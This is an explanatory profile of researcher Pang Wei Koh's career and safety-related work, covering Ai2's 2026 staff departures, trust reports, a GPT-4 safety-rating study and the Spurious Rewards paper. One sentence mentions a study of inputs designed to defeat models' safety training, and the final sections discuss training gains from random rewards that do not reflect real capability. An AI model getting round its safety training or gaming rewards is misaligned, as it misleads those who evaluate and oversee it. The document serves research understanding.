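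OLMoTrace won the best demo award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Koh's homepage lists no other award from ACL, so the "best paper awards" in his Schmidt Sciences biography must include this one. His other honors from these years are a 2024 AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, for work on models that reason from sources, and a Google ML and Systems Junior Faculty Award. He probably received the Google award after December 2023, since his biography from that month doesn't list it.

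### Changes at Ai2 in 2026

Ai2 lost many of the people behind Olmo in 2026. On March 12 the institute announced that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him for its Superintelligence team, along with Hajishirzi, former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's work on models that handle images and text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington, so Hajishirzi could continue to supervise students with Koh. GeekWire later counted at least ten people who had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft, including Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who had worked with Koh on OpenScholar.

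Money was part of the reason. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said a nonprofit could hardly afford to compete with companies spending billions on the largest models. The institute's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its annual grant to Ai2 with funding for individual proposals and would favor practical uses of AI over building general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's work and mission had not changed. Programs for 2026 already had full funding, and Ai2 said it would continue to develop open models. Smith stayed and leads a $152 million project, backed by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science.

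Neither GeekWire article lists Koh among those who left. An undergraduate, Minheng Wang, joined his university group that spring. It is less certain whether Koh still has a post at Ai2. In August 2026 his AI2050 biography no longer mentioned the institute, but another Schmidt Sciences page still listed him as a visiting research scientist there. He was still working with Ai2 researchers on DR Tulu 2, but that paper also had authors from the University of Washington and two other universities, so his work on it doesn't show that he has a post at Ai2.

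## What has Koh said and written about AI safety?

Koh has said little about AI safety in his own name. There is no known statement by him on existential risk, regulation or slowing AI development, and no known interview with him from 2025 or 2026. He has mostly published research on the subject, along with two long reports that he signed with dozens of others.

### Profiles and the Singapore conference

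The closest things to personal statements are two short third-person descriptions of his work. The first, the 2022 profile in MIT Technology Review, describes machine-learning systems as brittle and says Koh tries to make them more robust by working closely with practitioners and experts in each field.

The second describes the project for his 2024 AI2050 fellowship. Schmidt Sciences lists the project under "Assurance", a term engineers use for evidence that a system will behave as intended. Koh wants models to rely less on their parameters, which are often impossible to interpret, and more on sources they look up. Given a medical question, such a model would find peer-reviewed papers in credible journals, combine their findings and show which source supports each part of the answer. OpenScholar already does much of this for scientists, though such a model can still choose the wrong papers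 or misread what it finds.

Koh was also a delegate at the first Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good, on December 4–6, 2023. In her *Opening Remarks*, the minister Josephine Teo pointed him out in the audience and noted that Singaporeans had been first authors of the winning ICML papers two years in a row, Koh in 2017 and Lydia Liu in 2018. According to Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, in *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), 42 delegates took part. Together they wrote 12 questions about developing and using AI, each with possible approaches, known difficulties and signs of progress. According to the foreword to *The SCAI Questions* (2023), the questions do not necessarily represent any participant's views. The conference's page on Koh has only a biography, so it is unclear which ideas were his.

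### Two reports with many authors

In April 2020, while still a doctoral student, Koh published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* with 58 co-authors (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could earn trust. Many companies had adopted ethics principles by then, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. The report compares trust in AI developers with trust in aircraft makers, which passengers trust because laws, technical standards and institutions keep flying safe, not because of advertising.

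The report's central proposal is that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning claims specific enough that evidence could show them to be likely or unlikely. "Our scanner software is safe" doesn't qualify. A stated error rate at hospitals that supplied no training data does, because someone else can measure it. The report recommends ten mechanisms to make such checks possible, including these:

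- Third-party audits, so that companies don't just assess themselves. The recommended first step is modest, a task force to work out how to conduct and fund the audits.
- Bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws in an AI system.
- Government money for computing power at universities, so that academics can test what companies say about large models.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments still have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

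Koh is listed 12th. After the five lead authors, the order roughly follows contribution, so he probably contributed more than most. But a contribution could be as small as reviewing one section, and according to a note on the first page, being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the report, except for the lead authors. The report is therefore weak evidence of his own views on policy.

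The second report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, examines models that learn from broad data and that developers then adapt to many tasks. One main concern is that every adapted version inherits the original's defects. Koh's publication list gives 116 authors, mostly in alphabetical order, but each section names its own, so it is easier to tell who wrote what than in the first report. Koh was sixth of seven authors on the section about distribution shift. Four other people wrote the section on AI safety and alignment, which discusses catastrophic risks.

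Koh's section argues that foundation models are a promising but incomplete way to cope with distribution shift. Its main evidence in favor is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with text. CLIP and an older network each correctly classified 76% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP was 35 percentage points more accurate. Most other techniques for improving robustness had made little difference on such tests.

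However, CLIP did much worse on satellite images, and language models could not keep up with changing facts without retraining. Broad training data can also contain the same kind of misleading shortcut as the water behind the waterbirds. According to the section, working out which shifts these models can handle is a major open problem.

### How language models judge safety

In a 2023 study, Koh and 10 co-authors examined whether the safety training of AI models withstands inputs designed to defeat it. The next year he studied whether language models agree with people about what is safe. Developers had begun to use models in place of human raters to train chatbots and check their answers.

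*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compares safety ratings from five language models with those of 112 people. It uses an existing set of 350 conversations on sensitive topics between people and LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Each rater had judged every conversation for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarization, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who saw any of these problems. The models rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and these ratings were compared with the share of raters who had found it unsafe. GPT-4 did best when it analyzed the conversation before giving a rating. In the table, GPT-4's ratings are reduced to safe or unsafe, like the human ones.

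| Rater | Correlation with the average of all 112 people |
| --- | --- |
| Median person | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| Average of three random people | 0.72 |

GPT-4 was thus closer to the average than about 81% of the individual raters were. This is a weak test, because one person's ratings reflect a lot of personal taste, and averaging just three people's ratings beat the model. When the team randomly split the raters into two halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95. The overall average was therefore very stable, and random noise among the raters can't explain why GPT-4 disagreed with it.

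In some of the disagreements, GPT-4 was more lenient than people about advice and stricter about prejudice. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people found unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people found safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had either made a biased statement that most raters didn't find harmful, such as a positive stereotype, or responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

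The team also found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 agreed with ten groups of raters, defined by race and gender, but the dataset was too small to rule one out. For example, a random set of raters as large as the group of Latina women could have had a correlation with GPT-4 anywhere between 0.44 and 0.64. In a separate test with a clearer result, GPT-4 could not predict whether white raters or Black, Asian or Latino raters would find a given conversation more unsafe. A developer who replaced human raters with GPT-4 would therefore have got something close to the average opinion without learning who disagreed with it. These results are for English conversations and models from 2024, and different instructions to the raters or the models could have changed them.

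### Spurious rewards

Koh's most surprising recent result, in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), is about how models learn from rewards. It matters for safety because developers use reinforcement learning to shape what models do, and a higher test score may not mean that a model has learned what the reward was supposed to teach. Koh is 13th of the paper's 14 authors. Four people shared first authorship, including his students Rulin Shao, Rui Xin and Scott Geng. The group also published a blog version, which is the closest thing to a blog post by Koh from 2025 or 2026. His AI2050 fellowship and Singapore's AI Visiting Professorship Programme helped fund the work. The professorship appears to date from 2024, judging by its award number.

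The study used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts math problems and a program gives it 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm was GRPO, also used for DR Tulu. Shao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with worse ones and kept everything else the same. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test before training.

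| What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models, which come from other families, mostly changed little or got worse when trained with the same random or wrong rewards. Both OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct.

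Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a habit from the models' earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code more than 95% of the time. The Llama models never wrote code. One version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the rest, so strengthening the habit could only lower its accuracy.

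To test this explanation, the team made models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while one Llama model fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved just as much on MATH-500 when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have encouraged mostly sound reasoning.

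Random rewards are harder to explain. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so the increases and decreases from coin-flip rewards would cancel out completely if not for a rule called clipping, which limits how far each round of training can move the model. If the limit is 20%, further rewards have no effect once a word's probability has risen by more than that, but penalties still do. The reverse is true once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

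If the model chose a word 10% of the time, the limits are 8% and 12%, and the rule can push the probability back from either one. If it chose a word 90% of the time, the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach, so the rule can only push the probability back up from the lower limit, 72%. On balance, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python. When the team turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance.

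Other researchers have questioned how much of the improvement was real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated the models' starting scores, and that training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. The Python experiment supports their argument, since adding one sentence to the prompt raised scores by 15 points, compared with 21 for random rewards.

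Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also tested random and incorrect rewards and attributed the gains to contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorized answers and identifies layers of the network involved in recalling them. The original paper's results on AIME, a US math competition, fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on problems from the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest, which took place too late to be in any of the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The AIME results were noisy, however, and memorization and clipping could both contribute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that it describes as free of contamination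 and found that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

In the June 2025 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they presented clipping as the explanation and stated that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The summary for the ICML 2026 version recommends that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include a run with spurious rewards for comparison.
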